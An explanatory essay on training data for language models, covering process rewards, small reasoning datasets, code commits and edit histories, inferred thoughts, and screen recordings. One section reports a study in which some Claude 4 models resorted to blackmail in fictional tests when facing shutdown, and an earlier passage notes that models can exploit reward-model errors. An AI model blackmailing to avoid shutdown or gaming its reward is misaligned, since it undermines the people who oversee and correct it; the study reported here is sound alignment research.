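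Step labels are expensive, especially when only an expert can tell whether a step is right. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute that uses known final answers instead of human labelers. A model continues from each step many times, and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. If nine in ten continuations succeed from "Brad gets 20 dollars" but only one in ten from "Brad gets 25 dollars", the 25-dollar step is probably wrong.

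Researchers still use the human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a fifth of PRM800K. But reward models make mistakes, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to score well on one may learn to exploit those mistakes instead of reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the reward model with fixed checks that a program can run on each step. These checks work only where someone can state in advance what a valid step looks like.

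### A thousand examples from another model

By 2023 developers were also using stronger models to write the problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on problems and solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of GSM8K. This raised the model's score on the GSM8K test from 44.6% to 68.2%. The researchers still used the contractors' original problems to train a second model that chose among the first one's solutions, which raised the score to 81.5%.

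Two projects in early 2025 suggested that a model might need very few worked solutions. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, each with a long reasoning trace. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%. When the model was about to stop early, the researchers could make it continue by adding "Wait". This raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two questions out of 30.

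*LIMO* (2025) fine-tuned a model on just 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME problems, better than earlier models fine-tuned on a hundred times as much data. The paper argues that pretraining had already given the model the knowledge it needed, so a few good examples were enough to show it how to use that knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result in the same way.

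If so, finished text had taught these models more than their ordinary answers showed. But the small example counts cover only the last stage of training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1 traces came from Google's Gemini, and that a later version used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead. Both models had been trained on far more than a thousand examples, so s1 may have been copying a way of working that took much more training to develop. Imitation also may not be the best use of a small set of examples. *LIMR* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat using all 8,523, and that it could be particularly effective for smaller models.

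None of this shows that a model's solution teaches better than a person's solution to the same problem. A fair test would keep the questions the same and change only who wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues came close to this in 2022, and the human solutions did slightly better, though the model that wrote the alternatives was much weaker than Gemini or R1.

### Reasons for behaving well

Developers face a similar choice when they teach a model how to behave. They can show it good actions alone, or also explain why those actions are good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models resorted to blackmail.

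The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests. The first dataset contained about 10,000 invented cases similar to the tests, in which the assistant always did the right thing. For the second, Claude wrote its responses under extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, as STaR does with its hints. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often than those in the first dataset. In the third, Claude advised people facing dilemmas of their own, and none of the cases resembled the tests.

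| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with fuller reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though Claude only gave advice in training and had to act in the tests. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit.

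The subject matter alone can't explain this. Claude had revised each piece of advice while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The revision probably improved the reasons, but it may have changed other things too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

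Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, some of which narrated a character's decisions and feelings. In another set of experiments, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Like the advice, these were finished texts that a model had written to reach the right conclusion. The reasons in the advice were also explanations for a reader, since the researchers had switched off Claude's separate reasoning trace. Training on a rationale can apparently improve a model's conduct even when the rationale doesn't record how a decision was made.

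It is less clear how far this extends. Training on cases like the tests improved test scores but not the results of separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out that Claude would still act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover. They also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored perfectly on the blackmail tests.

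## Edit histories, code commits and document revisions

Paying people to write out their thinking is slow and expensive, but many people already keep a partial record of their work for other reasons. Wikipedia stores past versions of its articles. Programmers use tools such as Git to store successive versions of their code, partly so they can undo a change that goes wrong. These records contain the earlier text, the change, and often a short reason for it, none of which a reader can see in the final version.

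Suppose that a program analyses passenger counts for each day's ferry sailings:

```
def average(counts):
    total = sum(counts)
    return total / len(counts)

def busiest(counts):
    return max(counts)
```

On a day with no sailings, the first function tries to divide by zero and the program crashes. A programmer adds two lines, marked here with plus signs:

```
 def average(counts):
+    if not counts:
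+        return 0
     total = sum(counts)
     return total / len(counts)
```

The programmer then stores the change as a commit, with the message "Fix crash on days with no sailings". Someone who reads only the finished program will see the two lines, but not that they were missing at first or what went wrong without them. A developer can make three training examples from the commit:

| What the model gets | What it has to predict |
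|---|---|
| The old code and the message | The two new lines |
| The old code and the two new lines | The message |
| The new code and the change just made | The programmer's next change |

The next change is probably a similar check in `busiest`, which also crashes when there are no counts.

### The probability of a whole history

An ordinary language model gives a probability to the final version of a document. Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, gave one to the document's whole history instead. If $x_0$ is the blank page and $x_N$ the final version, then

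$$p(x_1, \dots, x_N \mid x_0) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The probability of a version is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that end in it. The history therefore plays the same role as the hidden thought $Z$ behind a text, except that some of the history has been saved.

Reid and Neubig collected about 2.5 million revisions from Wikipedia and 2.3 million from 700 Python projects. Their model first predicts which words to keep, delete or replace and where to insert more, then generates the new words. They scored it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. On Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 57.3 with only the current version as input to 50.8 with the two previous versions added. On code, it fell from 34.2 to 29.5.

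By default, the model almost always kept every word, because people leave most of a document unchanged in any one revision. Reid and Neubig had to make keeping words less likely before the model would edit much. It had also learned from vandalism on Wikipedia. In one sample, it replaced a sentence about Europe with gibberish, and in the next revision it restored some of the geography but left the gibberish in.

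### Plan, edit, explain, repeat

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PEER*, added reasons and sources to this process. Their model reads a text and up to three reference documents, writes a plan such as "fix grammar errors", and makes the edit. It can then explain the edit and repeat the process on the new version. They trained it on about five million Wikipedia edits, using each edit's comment as both the plan and the explanation. But Wikipedia editors usually write these comments when they save, so the model learned to plan from notes people wrote after editing.

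The comments were still useful. On a Wikipedia test set, PEER's edits matched 26% of the real changes when it had comments and reference documents, compared with 15% when it had neither.

Most text has no edit history, so Schick and colleagues trained another model to undo edits. This model takes a finished news article or forum question and predicts an earlier version. They then trained PEER to turn the predicted version into the real text. This training raised PEER's score in every new subject they tried, for example from 6.8% to 11.6% on questions about politics.

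They also compared PEER's introductions to Wikipedia articles with those of a model trained on the same data to write in a single pass. The single-pass introductions shared slightly more words with the real ones, scoring 38.4 against PEER's 37.7, but PEER's were more faithful to the reference documents on an automatic measure. When people supplied plans as vague as "Add more information", PEER did better on both measures, so it seems to have been better at carrying out plans than at making them.

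The search engine that found PEER's reference documents could use the finished version of each paragraph, so PEER didn't learn to do research. It was as if someone had handed the ferry leaflet's author the right page of the council minutes before the author thought to look for it.

Researchers have collected revisions of scientific papers too. IteraTeR, a dataset from 2022, includes successive versions of preprint abstracts, with labels for the purpose of each edit. ARIES, which Mike D'Arcy and colleagues released in 2023, links reviewers' comments on papers to the changes that authors made in response. Reviewers wrote these comments before the authors made the changes, so the comments can't be excuses the authors thought of later. But the public versions of a paper can be months apart, and only detailed recordings of the writing process, such as ScholaWrite, show what happened in between.

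### Four terabytes of commits

There is far more material of this kind for code. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) built CommitPack, almost four terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. Commit messages often read like instructions, so the researchers trained models to produce the new code from the old code and the message. For fine-tuning, they reduced 58 million commits to about 700,000, mostly by filtering on the message, which had to begin with a verb such as "add" or "fix" and could not contain certain phrases.

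They fine-tuned StarCoder, a model with 16 billion parameters, and tested it on short Python problems:

| Fine-tuning data | Bugs fixed | Programs written correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8.7% | 33.6% |
| Chat dialogues | 23.1% | 46.4% |
| Chat dialogues and commits | 30.4% | 46.2% |

The commits made the model better at changing code but not at writing it from scratch.

StarCoder's pretraining data also included some commits. When Muennighoff and colleagues presented each bug as the "before" half of a commit, the model fixed 32.7% of them without fine-tuning. It had apparently learned a good deal about fixing bugs from those commits, but an ordinary request didn't elicit that ability.

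It is less clear that commits are better than finished code for pretraining as a whole. A small model trained only on commits fixed 3.2% of the Python bugs, compared with 6.5% for a similar model trained on ordinary files for the same number of tokens. Results in other languages were mixed. The comparison is weak evidence because the scores are so low and the commit model was trained on six languages instead of three.

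Researchers still use the filtered commits. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) trains on them together with two collections of synthetic edits.

### Rewarding the change that developers accepted

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used code history to score a model's own attempts at fixing bugs. They started from about 11 million pull requests, proposed changes that other developers can discuss and accept or reject. They used only accepted requests and trained on those that fixed a reported bug. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters read the bug report and the relevant files, wrote out its reasoning, and proposed a change. Each attempt scored −1 if its format was wrong, and otherwise between 0 and 1 depending on how closely the text of the change matched the developers'.

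This method doesn't require running the code, which is often difficult for old projects, but text similarity is a crude measure of whether a change works. In the ferry program, `if len(counts) == 0:` would work as well as `if not counts:`. But `if counts:` would be wrong, because the function would return 0 whenever there were sailings and still crash when there were none. The standard Python tool that Wei and colleagues used gives the correct alternative a score of 0.65 for similarity to `if not counts:` and the wrong one a score of 0.83.

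Training with this reward still improved the model's ability to fix bugs. In a test on real bugs, where the model got the right files and one attempt, the Llama model trained this way fixed 34.8%. The same model fixed 29.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on a mixture that included worked solutions based on the same pull requests. Without either kind of training, it fixed only 5.4%, mostly because it got the format wrong. Rewarding only exact matches was less effective because the model almost never produced one.

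Wei and colleagues also reported better mathematics scores, with a rise from 63.2% to 73.7% on one test. Most of this gain came from writing answers in the required format. With more lenient marking, the score rose only from 70.9% to 73.7%. They describe the method as a way to recover developers' reasoning, but the reward depends only on the code change, so any reasoning that led to the same change would have earned the same reward.

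### Commits are edited too

Programmers tidy their commit histories before sharing them, much as authors tidy their drafts. Suppose the ferry programmer first made the function return `None`, found that this broke the page that displays the averages, and changed it to return 0. The programmer can use Git to squash both attempts into one commit, with a message that describes only the version that worked. Some projects prefer this because reviewers want to read a single clean change. If the programmer had also tried rewriting the whole program on a separate branch and given up, they might well have deleted the branch. Christian Bird and colleagues warned other researchers about rewritten Git histories in 2009.

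Researchers tidy the data again. CommitPack leaves out every commit that changes more than one file, and the filtered version also drops messages containing "work in progress" or "I'm". Schick's team removed Wikipedia edits that someone later reversed. These choices make sense for teaching a model to make good changes, but they also remove many failed changes.

How much survives depends on how often the record takes a snapshot:

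| Record | Rough time between entries | What it would show of the ferry fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | Under a second | Typing `None`, deleting it later, and typing `0` |
| Saves | Minutes | One version with `None` and a later one with `0` |
| Commits | Hours or days | Two added lines and a message |
| Releases | Weeks or months | The same two lines among many other changes |

Even a record of every keystroke would leave out the broken page of averages, although a full record of a software agent's work would include it. But a more detailed record isn't always better. Most keystrokes are just typing, and the commit may be all a model needs to learn how to fix this kind of bug.

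### Histories that nobody wrote

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, point out that commits reflect how often programmers save their code, which may not match the steps in which they write it or think about it. Their solution is to invent the steps. Their method, LintSeq, uses a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it:

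1. Take a finished program and delete a line at random.
2. Run the linter, and delete any other lines that no longer work.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Reverse the order, which gives a series of insertions that builds the program from an empty file.

If LintSeq deletes `total = sum(counts)` from the repaired ferry program, the next line refers to a total that doesn't exist, so LintSeq deletes that line too. The remaining code in `average` handles only days with no sailings. In this invented history, the special case comes before the main calculation, although the real programmer added it last.

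Piterbarg and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 89,000 programs, presented either whole or as sequences of invented edits generated by LintSeq. Training on the edits raised average scores on four coding tests by 1.1 to 4.3 points for models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters. The advantage grew when models had many attempts at each problem, because the edit-trained models' attempts were more varied. However, these models learned only to insert code, because LintSeq's edits include no deletions.

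LintSeq works from only the finished program and a linter, so the improvement must come from how it presents the code, not from information about what the original programmers did. One likely reason is that each insertion is a small piece that fits with the code already there. When the researchers removed lines at random without a linter, two small models scored 24% to 30% lower. LintSeq also produced five histories for each program, which may explain the variety. A whole program, read from top to bottom, is also only one possible order of writing, and probably not the one its author followed.

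*D3*, a dataset from 2025, applies the idea on a larger scale. It contains 8 billion tokens of invented edits to 850,000 Python files, with reasons written by a language model. Small Llama models trained on it before fine-tuning scored 3 to 6 points higher on writing and fixing code than models that were only fine-tuned, though some of the gain may have come from training on more code. *Directional Diffusion-Style Code Editing Pre-training* (2025) combines the two approaches by inventing intermediate steps between the old and new code in real commits.

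### Predicting a programmer's next edit

Invented histories are less suitable for a tool that has to guess what a particular person will do next. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines this task as using a programmer's recent actions to predict where the next change will be and what it will contain. After the ferry fix, a good tool would point to `busiest` and offer the same two lines. *NES* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Ant Group that uses one model to locate the next change and another to write it. GitHub (2025) offers a similar feature in Copilot, its coding assistant.

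GitHub first trained its model on the company's own pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code or the line that someone was typing, and it often did nothing. It performed worse than an ordinary language model without this training. Pull requests show code after its author has finished, so they contain few half-typed lines. GitHub switched to recordings of people editing. This is good evidence that tidy histories leave out something a model needs, though GitHub's account of the failure gives no figures.

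Commits can still provide much of the training data. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system trained first on CommitPack and then on examples that included a programmer's recent edits. After the second stage, the system made 60 correct changes out of 122, up from 51. This suggests that the second stage helped, but the test is too small to be sure.

These tools also have to avoid interrupting the programmer with unneeded suggestions. Developers of Visual Studio Code (2026), Microsoft's code editor, tested their model both on cases where it should stay on the current line and on cases where it should suggest another place. Xu and colleagues' model made no edit in 89% of the cases that needed none. Further training that compared the model's wrong edits with the right ones raised this to 92%.

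When a programmer renames a function, existing tools can find every place that uses the old name without guessing. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) therefore leaves such edits to tools and uses a model for those that depend on meaning.

Companies that make coding tools are well placed to collect the rest. According to Tessl's *github to use copilot interaction data for training by default*, GitHub has decided to train on people's use of Copilot unless they opt out. GitHub has promised not to train on code merely stored in private repositories, but Copilot also processes that code while its owner works on it.

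## Reconstructing the thoughts behind existing text

Edit histories exist for only a small part of what people have written. For the rest, developers have only the finished text, but they could ask a model to guess what the author was thinking and then train on the guesses. Ruan and colleagues tried this and call it decompression because they regard web text as compressed thought.

As before, $Z$ is the unrecorded thought, $X$ is the text, and $p(X)$ is the sum of $p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$ over all possible thoughts. Restoring the thought means going back from $X$ to $Z$, and Bayes's rule says how:

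$$p(Z \mid X) = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{p(X)}.$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the sum for $p(X)$ covers every thought that anyone could put into words. Ruan and colleagues instead train an inference model, $q(Z \mid X)$, to read a text and write likely thoughts for it. Since the thoughts are in ordinary language, the same language model can learn both to infer them and to use them.

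### Adding thoughts to a web page

The training data takes four steps to make and use:

1. Split a document at sentence ends into pieces averaging about eight sentences.
2. Show a model each piece and the three before it, and ask for the background knowledge and reasoning that the piece leaves out.
3. Toss a coin. On heads, put the thought before its piece, so that the trained model learns to think and then write. On tails, put it after, so that the model learns to infer a thought from a text. Markers show which is which.
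4. Train on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.

For the leaflet about Marl Point, the thought might be "A new bridge takes passengers from a nearby ferry, and a ferry with few passengers can't pay its crew." A model given this thought should predict the sentence about the closure more easily.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini generated about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts for these pages. The researchers gave each version of TinyLlama a budget of 8 billion training tokens, then tested it on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

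| Further training on | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|
| The web pages alone, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different web pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The web pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

The first row is a weak comparison because its model went over the same pages about 16 times. But the thoughts also more than doubled the scores of a model that had 8 billion tokens of fresh text.

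In the last row, the researchers mixed the thoughts with randomly chosen passages instead of pairing each thought with its own passage, and no longer marked the thoughts off from the rest of the text. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by only three points, so much of the benefit there seems to have come from reading a lot of clear explanation by GPT-4o-mini, whatever text it was next to. Pairing and marking mattered far more on GSM8K, where the score fell by 13 points.

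### Bootstrapping with BoLT

The quality of the thoughts limits this method, so developers of a leading model would need an even better model to write them. Ruan and colleagues' way round this is BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts), in which a model improves its own supply. TinyLlama first learns from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts on 240 million tokens of text. It then writes four candidate thoughts for each piece of a larger collection, and a program gives each candidate the weight

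$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

The program picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trains on the chosen thoughts, and the new model writes the candidates for the next round.

The numerator is larger for thoughts that are likely in themselves and make the text likely, and the denominator corrects for thoughts the model proposes too often. Suppose a thought about the bridge and a thought about the cost of repairs have equal numerators, but the model proposes the bridge thought five times as often. When the program has one of each, it picks the repairs thought five times out of six. Over many draws, it picks the two about equally often, which is consistent with Bayes's rule.

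Drawing more candidates makes this correction more accurate. For $K$ candidates,

$$\log p(X) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w^{(k)}\right],$$

and the right-hand side gets closer to the left as $K$ grows. When Ruan and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight candidates, each increase led to a better trained model.

MATH scores rose for three rounds and then levelled off, although the fourth round still helped if the model was fine-tuned on MATH problems before the test. The bootstrapped models also beat models trained for the same number of tokens on the raw pages. On GSM8K without fine-tuning, scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of the models trained on raw pages. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

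*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) does something similar for stories and essays, which have no correct answer to check against. Its method, REER, starts from a good piece of writing and drafts a plan that could have led to it. It then rewrites the plan one segment at a time, keeping the version that makes the known piece most probable. On that measure alone, a plan that quoted the piece would score best. BoLT's weights discourage such copying, because a thought that contains the whole text is about as improbable as the text itself.

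### Thinking before the next word appears

A model can also write its thoughts before it sees the text that follows. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extended STaR from questions with known answers to ordinary web pages, where the next words serve as the answer. The model writes several short thoughts after every token, and training reinforces those that make the next few real tokens more probable than the average thought does.

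The researchers trained Mistral 7B this way on technical web pages. Without training on the test tasks, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on everyday-knowledge questions. The gains were smaller with more general web pages. The thoughts hardly improved predictions of the average token and helped mainly with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

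Writing thoughts at every token is slow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages until it can return to ordinary prediction without writing thoughts.

Two later methods changed the reward. Suppose that the leaflet has reached "The council sold it for" and the next word is "scrap". Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), have the model reason and then commit to a guess, which earns 1 if it matches the text and 0 if not. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the thought $c$ by how much it helps:

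$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is a slightly older, averaged version of the model that predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of "scrap" from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, it earns −0.69.

Dong and colleagues started from a model that could already reason, and trained it to predict tokens in competition problems and their solutions. Before this training, the model predicted 20.4% of the hardest tokens correctly when it answered directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it predicted 23.8% correctly with reasoning.

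RLP raised a small Qwen model's average on maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9%. After both versions received identical further training, the lead narrowed, with averages of 42.5% and 39.9%. A larger model's average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, but unevenly. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, rose from 54% to 79%, while its scores on two of the four maths tests fell.

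The thoughts that receive these rewards don't read much like an author's. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a page about vectors breaks off after "we can go over some". The model's thought lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates, notes that teaching materials often use such words there, and speculates about how the original page was formatted. The person who wrote the page wasn't guessing at an existing text. Quiet-STaR's useful thoughts are sometimes early attempts at the next words. Before "trickiest for students", for example, the model's thought included "the more difficult". Dong and colleagues say that Quiet-STaR's reward encourages this, because a model can score well by repeating the target word in its thought.

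### An expert reader's notes

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask a model to simulate an expert analysing a document, not the author writing it, and append the expert's thoughts to the document. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The one with added thoughts was trained on about a third as many documents, but scored 50.1% on GSM8K against the other's 19.2%, and 21.8% on MATH against 9.1%.

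They also tried a method closer to reconstruction. They fine-tuned a model to take a question and its finished answer and produce the thinking that came before the answer, then used it to write thoughts for ordinary documents. These thoughts led to better scores than the expert reader's notes on five tests and worse scores on three, mostly by small margins. If the benefit came from restoring the original thinking, this version should have had a clearer advantage.

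The length of the thoughts also seems to depend only loosely on how much reasoning a document needs. Documents labelled as requiring advanced reasoning got only about 50% more thinking tokens than those labelled as requiring none.

Developers of later training recipes have inserted reconstructed thoughts into the text itself. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model adds them wherever they seem appropriate and leaves the original words unchanged.

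### Megadocs and the stronger model

Most of these results are test scores, which could improve because a model has seen more worked reasoning, even if it has learned nothing more about how people write. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2026) tests whether added thoughts help a model predict ordinary web pages it has never seen. It measures loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the real tokens, so lower is better.

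They trained models with 300 million parameters on just 200 million tokens of real web text, and used Llama 3.1 8B to produce up to 32 additions per document. In one version, the additions were separate paraphrases. In another, they joined all the paraphrases and the original into one long document, which they call a megadoc. The third version, also a megadoc, used Ruan and colleagues' prompt to insert thoughts at 32 points in the original.

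Real text alone gave a loss of 3.55. Separate paraphrases lowered it to 3.41, and inserted thoughts to about 3.34. To put these numbers in context, Kim and colleagues use an earlier estimate of how loss falls with the amount of real text, $D$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}} + 1.89.$$

Solving for $D$ at the two losses shows how much more real text would have had the same effect as the thoughts:

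$$\left(\frac{3.55 - 1.89}{3.34 - 1.89}\right)^{1/0.23} \approx 1.80.$$

The figure was 1.48 for separate paraphrases and 1.64 for joined ones. So thoughts did best, but a long document without thoughts achieved most of the improvement. Both kinds of megadoc also let the researchers train for about five times as many steps before the model began to overfit, which explains why the megadocs' advantage grew with the number of additions.

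Kim and colleagues note that Ruan's team saw no improvement in loss from thoughts on mathematical web pages. Ruan's team reported that loss fell from one round of BoLT to the next, but they were comparing bootstrapped models with one another, whereas Kim's baseline is a model trained on real text alone.

A bigger worry is that the small model may simply be acquiring knowledge from the larger one. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a thought that supplies "missing background knowledge" can pass on facts that appear nowhere in the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues say this concerns them more for thoughts than for paraphrases, but point out that a student model five times larger gained more from the additions. This is only partly reassuring, because the larger student was still much smaller than Llama and was trained on the same small amount of real text.

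More surprisingly, Wang and colleagues found that thoughts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters led to better scores on most tests than thoughts from one with 7 billion. A stronger model therefore doesn't always write more useful thoughts, though both of these models had learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The best evidence against the worry comes from Quiet-STaR and RLP, in which a model learns from its own thoughts and the only outside check is the real text. BoLT is an intermediate case because it needs GPT-4o-mini to get started.

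### The author's thoughts or merely useful ones

Evidence that these methods help doesn't show that they recover what authors were thinking. The methods differ in what they show the model and how they choose among the thoughts it generates.

| Method | Does the model see the passage before thinking? | Which thoughts it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| BoLT | Yes | Mostly those that are likely and make the passage likely |
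| REER | Yes | Those that make the passage most likely |
| Thinking-augmented pretraining | Yes | All of them |
| Quiet-STaR | No | Those that best predict the next few tokens |
| RPT | No | Those that lead to a correct guess |
| RLP | No | Those that improve the prediction of the next token |

Nothing in the last column depends on what the author thought. A thought could still match the author's, and sometimes the text makes any other thought unlikely. If a proof uses a theorem without naming it, the author almost certainly knew the theorem. The invented thought about the ferry is also right about what the leaflet's author came to believe.

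But the leaflet's author began by blaming the Depression, and nothing in the finished paragraph hints at this. Imagine a second author who remembered the bridge and typed the same paragraph straight through. The two texts are identical, so $q(Z \mid X)$ must give the same distribution over thoughts for both. At best, it would produce each author's thoughts as often as such authors occur. That requires the right $p(Z)$, which often can't be identified from finished text.

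BoLT's initial estimate of $p(Z)$ comes from GPT-4o-mini, which is instructed to use "concise, simple, and declarative language" in which every word is informative. False starts would break those rules, so the output is more finished text, without the hesitation. In one example, a web page explains a statistical method that works on data with an average of zero. The page's author says that discussing the old and new axes together is "very troublesome", so they will shift the data first. The part of the inferred thought that Ruan and colleagues print gives a textbook reason about variance and doesn't mention the inconvenience. The textbook reason is probably more useful to a learner, but the author's own words suggest that convenience was at least part of the motive.

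The thoughts also follow the order of the page, so the imaginary author now stops to think but still writes from the first word to the last without going back. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that one thought per passage may not capture how people plan a novel or a research paper.

Recorded drafts would allow a direct test. Give a model the finished text, have it infer a thought, and see whether the thought helps to predict what the author did along the way. If $D$ is now the record of deleted sentences, the order of writing and the sources consulted, the measure is

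$$\log p(D \mid X, Z) - \log p(D \mid X).$$

Suppose a model gives a deleted opening about the Depression a 1% chance when it sees only the leaflet, and a 3% chance when it also sees the inferred thought. The thought's score is then $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. One success could be luck, so the test needs many documents. It also needs a control, such as an expert reader's notes on the same text. If the notes predict the drafts equally well, the test gives no more reason to attribute the inferred thoughts to the author than the notes. Even a clear success would show only that the thoughts help predict what authors did, and they could still differ from what the authors were thinking.

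The KLiCKe corpus, which has keystroke logs for nearly 5,000 essays, might be large enough for such a test. It would be harder to start BoLT with records like these instead of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, because BoLT began with thoughts for 240 million tokens of text, while the ten students in ScholaWrite added about 119,000 words in four months.

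## Records of people and agents acting

A model can add a plausible thought to a help page, but the page still won't show what was on the reader's screen. An agent that uses a computer needs to know this, because it has to choose each click by looking at the screen. Suppose that a clerk at a ferry company wants to save one sheet of a spreadsheet as a PDF. A help page might say:

> To save a single sheet as a PDF, open the File menu and choose Export, then PDF. Select "Current sheet" and click Save.

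Here is a record of the clerk doing it:

| Step | What the clerk sees | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The March sheet | Clicks File |
| 2 | The File menu | Clicks Export |
| 3 | A list: CSV, PDF, Image | Clicks CSV by mistake |
| 4 | A warning that CSV files lose their formatting | Clicks Cancel |
| 5 | The March sheet, with no menu open | Clicks File |
| 6 | The File menu | Clicks Export |
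| 7 | The same list | Clicks PDF |
| 8 | A window with "Entire workbook" selected | Selects "Current sheet" |
| 9 | The same window with "Current sheet" selected | Clicks Save |
| 10 | The message "March.pdf saved" | Stops |

In a real recording, each observation would be a screenshot, and most of the actions would be clicks at particular coordinates. The help page covers steps 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9. It leaves out the mistake, the recovery from it, and the message confirming to the clerk that the job is done.

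### Why the web has instructions but few recordings

People write instructions for readers who have the program open and can find the File menu themselves. A list of someone else's clicks would only slow those readers down. Programmers' tools save successive versions of code, but most office programs don't keep a list of clicks that anyone could publish. A full recording would also show whatever else was on the screen.

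In *AgentTrek*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched a web collection of 20.8 billion entries and found about 18.8 million that were probably tutorials for using software. That is less than one entry in a thousand, but about 800 times the number of tasks in AgentNet, a large collection of desktop work. Some of the same researchers later recruited people to record themselves doing the tasks in AgentNet.

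### Working out the keys from a video

Many people publish videos of their screens, especially when they play games. A video shows what the player saw, but usually not which keys they pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way to recover the key presses from videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them.

The team, mostly at OpenAI, paid people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts what the player did at each moment in a stretch of video. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of video from the web, then trained another model to imitate the players in the labelled videos.

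Labelling is easier than imitation because the labeller can use what happened next, while an imitator has only the past and must infer what the player wants to do. If a menu opens, for example, the player probably pressed the key that opens it. Baker and colleagues found that the labeller needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitator, and it got 90.6% of key presses right. Their later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough. Recording players for 70,000 hours would have cost millions.

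Researchers have since applied the method to ordinary computer work. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trains its labeller on data from a program that clicks around live web pages, so it doesn't need people to record themselves. The labeller infers each action from two consecutive screens, which must make some actions hard to detect. Copying text, for example, changes nothing on the screen until the user pastes it. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) instead looks for clicks, drags, scrolls and typing in longer clips.

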